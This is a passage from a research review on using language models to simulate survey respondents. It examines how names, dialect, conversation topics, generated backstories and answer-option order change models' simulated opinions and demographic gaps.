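In a smaller check on GPT-5.2, with 150 requests per task, the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across the seven cue sources and the prompts without cues. The share of positive medical advice ranged from 72 to 92 percent. Repeating the same prompts changed these averages far less, so the ranges reflect the cues rather than chance.

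Some names on the lists suggest more than race. One list of White names includes Avrohom, Binyomin and Rivky, which suggest a Jewish family, and Aoife and Niamh, which suggest an Irish one. One list of Black names includes Percy, Mattie and Minnie, which many readers would associate with an older generation. A researcher using these names to compare races would also be comparing religions, national origins and ages.

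Dialect can change how well a model understands the question. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) retested models in other varieties of English on questions they had answered correctly in Standard American English. With African American and Singaporean English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions and by 7 to 20 points on a broad test of knowledge.

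In a simulated survey, a model that misreads a question reworded in dialect may spread its answers more evenly across the options. If the model is overconfident, that alone can reduce opinion distance, which could look like an improvement. A study of dialect cues would need to check that the model understands the reworded question before concluding that dialect helps it represent speakers more accurately.

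### Conversation topics as hidden cues

The topic of a conversation can matter much more than the user's identity. Kearney and colleagues placed 8,011 real conversations before their advice questions and found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave significantly different answers to users of different races and genders, on more than half the questions in some areas. They concluded that the models were extremely sensitive to identity, but they based this on how many differences were statistically significant, and with thousands of conversations even small differences can be significant.

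*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with three other models and measured the size of the differences between groups. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about two questions out of 50. By contrast, individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

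Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer each user's characteristics from a conversation. Gender and English proficiency were the only characteristics for which it beat always guessing the most common category. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4, while that strategy scored 73.2. In earlier work that they cite, models accurately identified users in conversations written by a language model, so such conversations seem to make the task easier. Results from synthetic conversations may therefore overstate how much a model learns from real ones.

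The conversation topic was usually the best predictor of the advice. Llama recommended higher salaries to users who had discussed luxury travel and lower ones to users who had discussed a job search. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users differed by an average of $1,483 if they shared both a topic and a demographic group, $1,508 if they shared only the topic, and $1,677 if they shared only the group.

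Political answers also depended on the conversation's topic. Conversations about racism, LGBTQ people or the plot of *The Handmaid's Tale* led to more liberal answers, while those about pets or immigration policy led to more conservative ones. If a Black woman discusses racism in the conversation history, a model's answers may therefore shift because of the subject, and they may hardly shift if she asks how to fix a leaking tap.

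The topics people choose to discuss are related to their identity. Younger users, for example, discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. A survey researcher could find this useful, because the topics people choose may reveal their opinions better than their race does. But each conversation history is evidence about one person, and a handful of histories cannot represent a group. The only direct evidence on opinions is limited to work by Long and colleagues, cited by Weeber and colleagues, in which models predicting people's opinions relied more on stated personas than on conversation history.

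### Identity inside the model

A cue may not affect an answer because the model does not detect the group it signals, or because the model detects the group but does not use that information. Researchers can try to distinguish these cases by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a user's characteristics from the activations of Llama and Gemma models that had processed a conversation. The probes generally did better than guessing in the later layers, but not by much. The activations therefore seem to contain only weak information about the user's identity after a real conversation.

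Stronger cues have a clearer effect. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped hints about race, gender or age, such as mentioning Kwanzaa. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters then each recommended five films. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the hints changed the activations and the list of films. With hints that the user was Black, the change in activations correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with the increase in films that GPT-4o classed as associated with Black people. Hints that the user was White had no significant effect on the films in any model.

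Yan and colleagues also removed the part of the activations that a type of hint had added. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender component lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and left race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race component reduced age-associated films nearly as much as race-associated ones. These interventions show that the internal signal influences the recommendations, but not that it represents the user's identity. A model may recommend films about Black culture after a mention of Kwanzaa only because the conversation was about Black culture. Yan and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish the effect of the topic from the effect of the user's inferred identity.

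Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined survey simulation itself, using labels and Pew questions. The model was mainly Mistral-7B in its base version, which has learned only to predict text. Robbani defined 169 groups by pairs of attributes, such as young Democrats or Asian Hindus, and compared two measures of how far apart the groups are:

1. For each pair of groups, Robbani averaged the Wasserstein distance between their real answers across up to 300 questions.
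2. For the same pair, Robbani measured how different the model's activations were when the prompt stated one identity or the other.
3. Robbani then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, which is high if groups that disagree more in reality are also further apart inside the model.

Robbani repeated this at 1,089 locations in the model and corrected for having picked the best one. The correlation reached about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income. For race and religion, it was only 0.2 to 0.3 and changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. Mistral-7B thus represents some political and economic differences fairly accurately, but it poorly represents the differences that names are usually meant to signal.

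Even accurate identity information had little effect on the model's answers. Stating a group's correct identity instead of a different one brought the answers closer to the group's real ones by about 0.004, or roughly 1 percent of the total distance of about 0.37. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but changing the persona moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points. The improvement was slightly larger in a version trained to follow instructions, at 3.9 percent of the total distance.

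Robbani also trained a probe to predict each group's answers from the model's activations, and its predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the real answers than the model's own output was. But the probe was no better than the model's output at ranking the groups on individual questions, and neither did much better than chance. Averaging the real answers of other groups, without any information about the target group, worked better than the probe. For groups defined by age and party, the average distance from the real answers was 0.133 with averaging, 0.211 with the probe and 0.300 with the model's own output.

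These results make it harder to attribute the small effects of names to weak cues. Mistral-7B's answers barely changed even though it received an explicit label every time. Similarly, a model may correctly identify Ms. Gadson as a Black woman and still answer as it would for anyone else, so asking it to guess her race is not enough to test whether the persona prompt works.

The finding that labels hardly matter comes from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and may not hold for larger or more recent models. Other models rely too heavily on labels, as GPT-4o did in Giorgi and colleagues' study. Robbani repeated the internal measurements in a second family of models with similar results, but tested only Mistral models for how much their answers depend on identity.

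Researchers could also apply Robbani's method to names to test whether a name gives the model a weaker signal than an explicit label or a different one. If "Ms. Gadson" and "a Black woman" produced nearly the same internal representation of the group but different answers, uncertainty about her identity could not explain the difference. If the name's representation fell between those of Black and White women, that would support the weak-signal explanation.

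## Backstories in place of demographic labels

The models in the previous section often couldn't recognise a user's race from a first name. A backstory can give a model far more information about a respondent than their group membership. Researchers use the word for three kinds of text, which differ most importantly in where their information comes from. Some backstories only restate labels in the first person, like the short profiles that Argyle and colleagues built from survey records. Others are life stories that a language model invented. A few use material from a real person, such as an interview transcript. An invented story can add vivid detail without adding any true information about the group, so good results with real interviews don't show that invented stories work.

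### How Anthology builds simulated respondents

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, introduced a method called Anthology, which has four steps:

1. Generate the stories. OpenAI's davinci-002, a base model with no post-training, answers an open-ended prompt that begins "Tell me about yourself." The prompt specifies no identity. Moon and colleagues collected about 10,000 stories this way.
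2. Estimate each storyteller's demographics. GPT-4o looks for explicit statements of age, income and education. For anything it doesn't find, and always for race, gender and party, Llama 3 reads the story and answers a demographic question 40 times. If 28 of the answers are "Black", the story has a 0.7 probability of being a Black person's.
3. Match the stories to the people who took the real survey.
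4. Ask the survey questions in sequence, keeping the model's earlier answers in the prompt.

The matching score multiplies the probabilities that a story fits each of the respondent's attributes. For a Black woman over 65, one story might have probabilities of 0.7 for Black, 0.9 for woman and 0.5 for over 65, which gives a score of 0.315. Another might have 0.4, 0.95 and 0.9, which gives 0.342. The second story scores higher, although its narrator is probably not Black. "Greedy" matching gives every respondent the highest-scoring story, even if other respondents already have it. The alternative uses each story at most once and maximises the total score. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that matches are poorer for minority groups, which have fewer stories to choose from.

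Before the survey begins, Moon and colleagues add the matched respondent's real demographic attributes to the end of the story. Anthology therefore uses the story alongside demographic labels, not in place of them. In the example above, the model would read a life story that is probably from someone of another race, followed by a statement that the narrator is Black.

### Results on three Pew surveys

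Moon and colleagues took six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys conducted in 2018 and 2021. They compared Anthology with two prompts from Santurkar and colleagues, which present the same attributes in a short biography (BIO) or as answered questions (QA). They also tested life stories that a chat model invented to match a respondent's demographics. The table shows opinion distances for two base models. The last row gives the distance between random halves of the human sample, which is a practical minimum.

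| Prompt | Llama-3-70B: food and medicine | Llama: politics | Llama: AI | Mixtral-8x22B: food and medicine | Mixtral: politics | Mixtral: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| QA | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Story written to order | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Open-ended story, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
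| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, open-ended stories beat the better of the two short prompts on all three surveys, by 3 to 10 percent. With Mixtral, they beat both short prompts on the food and medicine survey but did worse than BIO on the other two, and no version of Anthology beat BIO on the politics survey. Moon and colleagues nevertheless write that Anthology consistently outperformed the other methods on every measure.

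The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 18 percent in matching people's answers and 27 percent in consistency, which measures how closely the correlations between the model's survey answers resemble those between people's answers. In the results, both figures are gains for matched stories over randomly assigned ones, not over short prompts.

Moon and colleagues also broke down Llama's results on the food and medicine survey by group. Stories had the lowest distance in every group, but for people who were not White, the distance was only slightly lower than with QA (0.311 versus 0.323). Because that category combines all other races, the result doesn't show whether stories improve the simulation of Black or Hispanic respondents.

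The method also depends on base models. All three chat models Moon and colleagues tested on the food and medicine survey had distances above 0.4, and GPT-3.5 did worse with open-ended stories than with BIO. They argue that post-training pushes a model towards one helpful, unemotional voice. Most models in use have had such training, so this 2024 result gives little reason to expect that adding a story to a commercial chatbot's prompt will help.

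### Longer stories and partisan hostility

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) extended the stories into interviews. A base model answers ten questions from an American oral history project, and a second model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones or contain stray text such as computer code. The interviews average about 2,100 words.

Like Wang and colleagues, they wanted to know whether simulated respondents answer as a group's members would or as outsiders imagine they would. One of their tests used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points higher than Republicans rated it. Mistral-Small, a base model with 24 billion parameters, produced a gap of 0.05 with QA, 1.00 with the original Anthology stories and 1.02 with the interviews.

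This result is better evidence for backstories than a lower average distance, because it concerns a real disagreement between groups. The short prompts nearly erased the disagreement, and the stories restored more than half of it. But the groups were political parties, and one of the ten interview questions asks about political views, so the result may not extend to race or gender.

Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o reflections on each backstory, written by models playing experts such as psychologists. GPT-4o's gaps were close to the human ones, but its answers varied so little that the standardised difference, Cohen's d, was 3.6 for Democrats, compared with 2.2 among people. Other researchers have also found a lack of variety in chat models' answers, and the detailed backstories did not prevent it.

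### What Anamnesis adds

*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) turned this research into an open-source website for people who don't write code. The site offers 34,907 of the interview-style stories, each with estimated probabilities for every demographic category. A user writes a survey, chooses a target population and a model, and receives the answers as charts. The site can select the stories that best fit a description, or balance a sample of up to 50 across groups such as combinations of age and gender. It can also estimate new attributes, such as marital status, by questioning the simulated respondents.

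Yu and colleagues also supply new validation. They repeated the three Pew comparisons with the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompt | Food and medicine | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | 0.258 | 0.346 | 0.277 |
| QA | 0.235 | 0.392 | 0.180 |
| Anamnesis, greedy matching | 0.147 | 0.218 | 0.139 |

Distances fell by 23 to 37 percent compared with the better short prompt, much more than in 2024. The order of the steps had also changed. The model answered the survey using each story before Yu and colleagues matched the stories to real respondents, so it could not have read the matched person's labels. This makes the experiment a closer test of whether a story can replace labels, although in many stories the narrator states their background or politics.

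The stories were longer than in 2024, the pool was larger and the model was different, so any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement. The reported distances cover only the whole population, so they don't show whether simulated Black women answered more like real Black women. Yu and colleagues also used the same three surveys as Moon and colleagues.

In a second test, which did not use opinion polls, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the funnier of two captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. Its majority choice matched the human winner in 59.2 percent of 49 contests with backstories and 51.0 percent with short demographic descriptions. The average share of votes for the winning caption rose by 7.8 percentage points, which is more convincing than a difference of four contests. However, the task tests shared taste, so it provides little evidence about differences between groups.

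Yu and colleagues present Anamnesis as a tool for trying out surveys before giving them to people. They state that its outputs are predictions, not observations of human attitudes, and that researchers should confirm important findings with human participants.

### Which part of a story helps

Replacing "a Black woman" with a life story changes many things at once. The prompt becomes longer and switches to the first person. It may state the narrator's values and usually reveals something about social class and place. One of Moon and colleagues' narrators grew up poor in "the backwoods of this country" and sometimes went to school hungry. A pool of stories also makes the simulated respondents differ from one another, and that variation alone can reduce opinion distance.

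A few experiments separate the effects of some of these changes. Moon and colleagues assigned stories to respondents at random, which kept the length, voice and variety of the stories but broke the connection between each story and the respondent's labels. On the food and medicine survey, Llama's distance rose to 0.270, worse than with either short prompt. Length, a first-person voice and variety are therefore not enough, and the story also has to suit the person, or at least not contradict the labels that follow it.

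The stories written to match the demographic labels test whether adding invented detail helps. They beat BIO in three of the six comparisons in the table and lost in the other three. The open-ended stories beat BIO in four of the six. Neither result suggests that a story reliably improves on the labels alone.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, came closest to isolating the effect of narrative form. They gave three chat models 522 Korean thirty-somethings' answers to 65 survey items, presenting the same information either as a structured list or as a life story. The models then predicted whether each person would attend an exhibition and a concert, and how much they would pay. GPT-4o got every answer right for 21 participants (4.0 percent) with the list and for one with the story. The other two models also did better with the list, but the two formats were about equally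 good at reproducing group tendencies. These results may not extend to opinions, or to base models, which may handle stories better than chat models do.

Longer backstories seemed to help in Kang and colleagues' experiments. They generated stories from one, two, five or all ten interview questions, with average lengths from 598 to 2,107 words. As the stories grew, opinion distance fell on questions about how partisans think the other side sees them. But the added questions also change the content. The fourth is about the narrator's neighbourhood, the sixth about political views, the seventh about race and the ninth about vaccination. The improvement could come from the answers to these questions rather than from length. A fair test would compare the full interviews with equally long ones about, say, hobbies and daily routines.

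Stated values do seem useful. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found that short descriptions of people's values, based on their real survey answers, predicted national averages better than demographic descriptions did. None of these experiments varies class or place while holding the rest of the story constant. A backstory could therefore improve a simulation mainly by stating opinions close to the ones the survey measures, rather than by giving the model a better understanding of a demographic group.

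### The model's own views in the stories

The main objection to generated backstories is that a model fills the gaps in a person's life with its own assumptions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using about a million personas and six models. They compared how four types of persona voted in simulated US presidential elections. The types ranged from personas based only on census data to personas with increasing amounts of model-written detail.

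The more detail the models wrote, the further left the results moved, and at the extreme the Democratic candidate won every state. Yi-34B was an exception and leaned right. The personas based only on census data came closest to the real votes. More detailed descriptions were also more positive. The researchers found similar distortions in answers to OpinionQA questions.

An example from Kang and colleagues suggests how this could happen. When they asked a chat model for an interview with a Democrat, it invented Alex Rivera, the child of two Seattle teachers, who discovers programming at a summer camp, joins a start-up and volunteers as a mentor. They report that chat models kept writing about young professionals in technology, whatever group the researchers requested. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in personas generated from personality traits, which were mostly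 young, educated, White and politically progressive. If a model writes nearly the same persona for many different people, their simulated votes will also be nearly the same.

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, found a related problem with race. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, their values and an average day, then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions while posing as people with the same demographics. Lutz and colleagues' writing tasks lacked this comparison with real self-descriptions.

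The table gives some of the words that most distinguished each group from White people, in the models' texts and in the participants' own.

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, justice, uplift, jazz | skills, analytical, career, friendly |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, freedom |
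| Native American | ancestor, elders, traditions, wisdom | learn, business, festival, native |

Some of the human words also fit stereotypes. Each group had fewer than 30 members, so individual words may reflect one or two people. Still, on a measure of how far each group's texts departed from the rest, the models' texts scored 0.31 to 0.45 and the human texts scored 0.11. This supports Lutz and colleagues' premise that real self-descriptions differ little by race.

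The racial themes persisted when the prompt also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. These themes were often flattering. Texts by simulated Hispanic people averaged 0.81 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for texts by real Hispanic people. When the prompt gave only race, the models' texts were less varied for every minority group than for White people, a difference that barely appeared in the participants' texts.

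Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had models write these personas from labels such as "a 32-year-old Black woman", so a researcher who uses one as a backstory still brings in the label's stereotypes. The team did not have the personas answer a survey, so the effect on opinions is unknown.

### Matching, filtering and real material

Anthology avoids part of this problem by using base models and not telling them whom to write about. Matching then corrects the mix of people, so a surplus of young professionals in the pool need not carry over to the sample. But matching cannot correct inaccurate portrayals of each group. Suppose 70 percent of rural men over 65 vote Republican, but only 40 percent of a model's stories about such men describe Republicans. Selecting by age, gender and place gives the right number of older rural men, but only 40 percent of them will be Republicans. Matching on party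 as well would correct that percentage, but the simulated Republicans could still lean further left than real ones.

Selecting the best-matching stories could even favour the most stereotyped ones, because the model that estimates race can use only what a story contains. It may give a Hispanic narrator a low probability of being Hispanic if she writes about work and television, but a high one if she writes about her *abuela*. Yu and colleagues warn that their demographic estimates may contain such stereotyped associations. Researchers could check for this by comparing the marked words in the selected stories with those in real people's self-descriptions.

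The filter that Kang and colleagues use screens backstories for contradictions and stray text. It reduced opinion distance by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans, which shows how much these flaws can harm a simulation. By design, the filter places no limits on what a narrator believes or experiences, so a stereotyped backstory passes if it is consistent.

Basing backstories on material from real people removes the invented content. Yu and colleagues cite agents built from two-hour interviews, which reproduced survey answers well but were expensive to make. Moon and colleagues add that sharing living people's life stories raises privacy problems. Existing survey answers are a cheaper source. Abels and colleagues used them for their value descriptions, but the models' answers were still much less varied than people's, and the team had to adjust the spread afterwards using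 human data.

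## Changes in question wording and answer order

The experiments above mostly changed the persona and kept the question the same. Other experiments keep the persona fixed, or use none, and change only the question's wording or the order of its answer options. Listing "none" before "a lot" should not change a simulated Black woman's opinion of journalists. If answer order affects the model's answers more than her identity does, a gap between two groups, or between a name and a label, may come from the questionnaire's layout.

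### A preference for the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. The prompts contained no persona. Like Santurkar and colleagues, the researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters. They then repeated each question with its options in different orders, so that each option appeared under different letters.

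Every model had a substantial tendency to choose A, whereas a model that responded only to the content of the options would choose each letter equally often across all the orders. The tendency was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and training on instructions or human feedback did not weaken it.

Suppose a model chooses option A with probability 0.8 whatever the options are. On the question about sex, it appears to represent a population that is 80 percent male when "male" comes first and 20 percent male when "female" comes first. Averaging the two orders gives 50 percent, which looks realistic even though the content of the options had no influence on the answer.

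Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders in this way to remove the effects of letter and position. Base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but most of these models came no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

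If a model spreads its answers evenly, comparisons between groups will seem to show that it best represents whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics best, and matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that, within their demographic categories, the best-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers and the poorly matched groups had the least evenly spread. Lutz and colleagues found the lowest opinion distance for Black personas and the highest for White ones, which could have the same cause if Black Americans' answers to the study's questions were more evenly spread.

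### Typos and rewordings

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared how models react to altered questions with how survey researchers have found that people react. They changed Pew poll questions in five ways that affect human answers.

| Change to the question | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|
| Ask "Wouldn't you agree that ...?" | They agree more often |
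| Use "forbid" where another version has "not allow" | They answer differently, although the result is the same |
| Reverse the options in a written survey | They favour whatever is now near the top |
| Add "don't know" to a scale with a middle option | Fewer choose the middle option |
| Remove the middle option | They move to the moderate options beside it |

The researchers also made three kinds of change that do not affect how people answer, such as typing errors ("A woman wilp we elected U.S. president") and swapped letters. This produced 2,578 pairs of questions. Nine models, six of them versions of Llama 2, answered each version 50 times without a persona.

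No model responded as people do to all five kinds of change that influence human answers, and typing errors or scrambled letters significantly shifted every model's answers. The largest base version of Llama 2 came closest to the human pattern, but the errors still affected its answers on three of the five sets of questions. Llama 2's chat versions, which Meta had trained on human feedback, tended to respond less than the base versions to the changes that influence people and more to misspellings. Where misspellings affected both versions, the effect was on average 68 percent larger in the chat version.

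How well a model matched public opinion did not predict whether it reacted to changes in a question as people do. This is a problem for researchers who want to test question wording on simulated respondents before a survey, because a model may give roughly the right distribution of answers to the original question and still poorly predict how people would respond to a new version.

### Ten changes to 62 questions

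Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, repeated this kind of test with newer models and more changes. They chose 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and altered each in ten ways:

- Four changes affected the answer options. The researchers reversed them, removed "don't know", added or removed a middle option, or appended "This is very important to my research!" with a demand not to refuse.
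- Three introduced typing errors: a random wrong character, two swapped letters, or a character from a neighbouring key.
- Two changed the wording, by replacing five words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole question.
- One combined the paraphrase with the reversed options.

Nine models answered every version 25 times, again without personas. This produced 167,400 "interviews", each a single answer to one question.

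For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave exactly the same distribution of answers after a change.

| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Plea added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 76 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 81 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 73 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 39 | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust, but their measure favours overconfident models. A model that always gives the same answer can easily repeat its distribution exactly. If a model instead chooses one option 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, two sets of 25 answers to the same question will have identical counts only about 12 percent of the time. The smaller models varied more when they answered an unaltered question repeatedly, so part of their low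 scores reflects ordinary randomness.

The evidence for a preference for the last option is firmer. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5 percent to more than twentyfold (in Llama-3.1-8B). Each answer kept its number in both orders ("very important" was always 1), so the numbers cannot explain the shift. The models in the earlier study favoured a letter that normally comes first, so researchers can't assume that every model and format will shift answers in the same direction.

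Paraphrasing questions changed most models' answers more than substituting synonyms did. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash write the paraphrases and checked them by hand, though small changes in meaning could remain. Combining a paraphrase with reversed answer options changed the most answers in all but one model. Two published simulations usually differ in both wording and answer order, so tests that change one feature at a time may understate how much their results could differ.

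### Reversing the scale for simulated groups

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measured the order effect in simulated members of ten groups. They used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and conveyed identity in two ways. One was a label in the prompt, such as "a person that identifies as female". The other was fine-tuning. For this they used OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3-mini versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums such as AskWomen and AskALiberal. Those versions received no persona prompt.

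The models answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey, with the scale in its original order for half the answers and reversed for the other half. The researchers then converted every answer back to the original scale, from 0 to 1. Without an order effect, the average answer would be the same for both orders.

| Group | Label, original | Label, reversed | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned, reversed |
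|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Conservatives | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Men | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Reversing the scale moved the average by about 0.20 across all ten groups and both methods, which is equivalent to moving every answer 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale. The models favoured later options for every group.

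The answer order also changed which group scored higher. With explicit labels, liberals averaged 0.04 more than conservatives in the original order and 0.01 less in the reversed one. In the fine-tuned versions, women averaged 0.08 more than liberals in the original order and 0.06 less in the reversed one. Answer order can therefore affect scores more than the simulated identity does. These averages combine questions on subjects as different as religion and trust, so they don't measure an opinion, and gaps on single questions may be larger.

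Williams and colleagues attribute the order effect to the underlying model, because it appeared with both labels and fine-tuning, and suggest that the model's small size may have made the effect stronger. The effect still varied between groups, from 0.17 to 0.23 with labels and from 0.13 to 0.30 after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning directly on survey answers doesn't remove the problem either. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained models with 8 and 9 billion parameters on the European Social Survey. They measured errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for those with no overlap. On questions not seen in training, the average divergence from people's answers was 0.024 or 0.031, depending on the base model. In a pilot with 256 simulated respondents, reversing the option labels shifted the models'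 answers by 0.112 with the team's full method and 0.123 with a simpler one.

The pilot is small, and Huang and colleagues keep it separate from their main results, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the shift is several times the models' apparent error. One possible reason is that the training prompts always numbered the scale the same way. A model could then learn that people with a certain background often answer "2", and keep answering "2" even when that number stands for a different answer.

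### How order can create or reverse a gap

In an invented example, simulated women score 0.08 higher than simulated men on a question, and reversing the order of the answer options lowers both groups' scores by 0.20.

| Order of options | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original for both | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Reversed for both | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Original for women, reversed for men | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
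| Reversed for women, original for men | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| Each order half the time | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

If the two groups see different orders, the gap can more than triple or change direction. This could happen when a researcher compares results from two studies, or shuffles the options separately for each persona but runs only a few personas. Survey researchers guard against it by showing each order equally often, which is called counterbalancing. The last row shows that counterbalancing recovers the original gap when the order affects both groups equally.

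It is less effective when the order affects one group or cue more than another. Suppose that position alone decides a share *w* of a model's answers, by sending them to the last option. The rest reflect the persona and average *t* on the scale from 0 to 1. Then

- original order: (1 − w) × t + w
- reversed order: (1 − w) × t
- average of both: (1 − w) × t + w/2.

The results from the two orders differ by *w*, but averaging them doesn't recover *t*. The average is closer to the middle of the scale than *t* is, and the gap grows with *w*. In the next example, a label and a name produce the same opinion (*t* = 0.20), but answer position determines more of the answers when the prompt uses the name. The values of *w* are the smallest and largest order effects that Williams and colleagues found.

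| Cue | w | Original order | Reversed order | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Name | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

In a counterbalanced study, the name and the label would appear to produce different opinions, with a gap of 0.05. This gap would come from their different sensitivity to order. Reporting the two orders separately for each cue would show this, because the answers move by 0.30 between orders under the name and by only 0.13 under the label.

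Counterbalancing can also reduce opinion distance without improving the model. In the earlier example, the group's answers about journalists were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, from "a lot" to "none". A model that always chooses the last option has a distance of 0.67 in the original order and 0.33 in the reversed one. Averaging its answers across the two orders gives 50 percent "a lot" and 50 percent "none", with a distance of 0.23. This is lower than in either order alone, even though the model's answers don't depend on the question or the persona.

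### Ways of extracting an answer

A model's sensitivity to option order depends partly on how the researcher obtains the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of obtaining answers in 32 million simulated responses. Ten open models received profiles of real survey participants and predicted their votes in one US and two German elections, or their answers to seven Pew questions. The researchers listed the options in the original and reversed order, both with and without letters, and measured how often the four versions led to the same answer for the same person.

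The table gives the agreement for four of the methods as Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Let the model write only a valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Have the model state a probability for every option | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Let the model reply freely, then classify the reply | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

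In the larger models, first-token probabilities were far less stable than written answers. They also matched human answers less well, and Ahnert and colleagues advise against using them for both reasons. Restricting the model to valid options generally gave the best predictions of individuals' answers, and asking it to state probabilities gave the best match to groups. The second result fits Jang and colleagues' finding that models can describe distributions they can't reproduce by answering repeatedly. Letting models reason before answering did not consistently help.

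These results cast some doubt on earlier comparisons of names and labels, since Lutz and colleagues used token probabilities. But the models studied by Rupprecht and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues gave written answers and still favoured later options. The agreement of 0.74 may also be hard to match in other surveys, because three of the four surveys asked about votes and the US election profiles included party identification, which limits how much order can affect the answer. A name that hints at race and gender is a much weaker predictor of how someone will answer.

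The labels on a response scale also affect a model's answers. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated answers to the European Social Survey and found that the model ranked countries correctly or in reverse depending on the response format. Naming the ends of the scale in words prevented the reversal. A model that confuses the ends of a numbered scale would likewise reverse the gap between two demographic groups, even if it otherwise represented both groups accurately.

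### Order effects in people

People's survey answers also depend on question wording and answer order, and a model that reproduced human order effects would be a better simulation than one with none. Order effects therefore count against simulated surveys only if the model's answers shift in a different direction from people's or by a very different amount.

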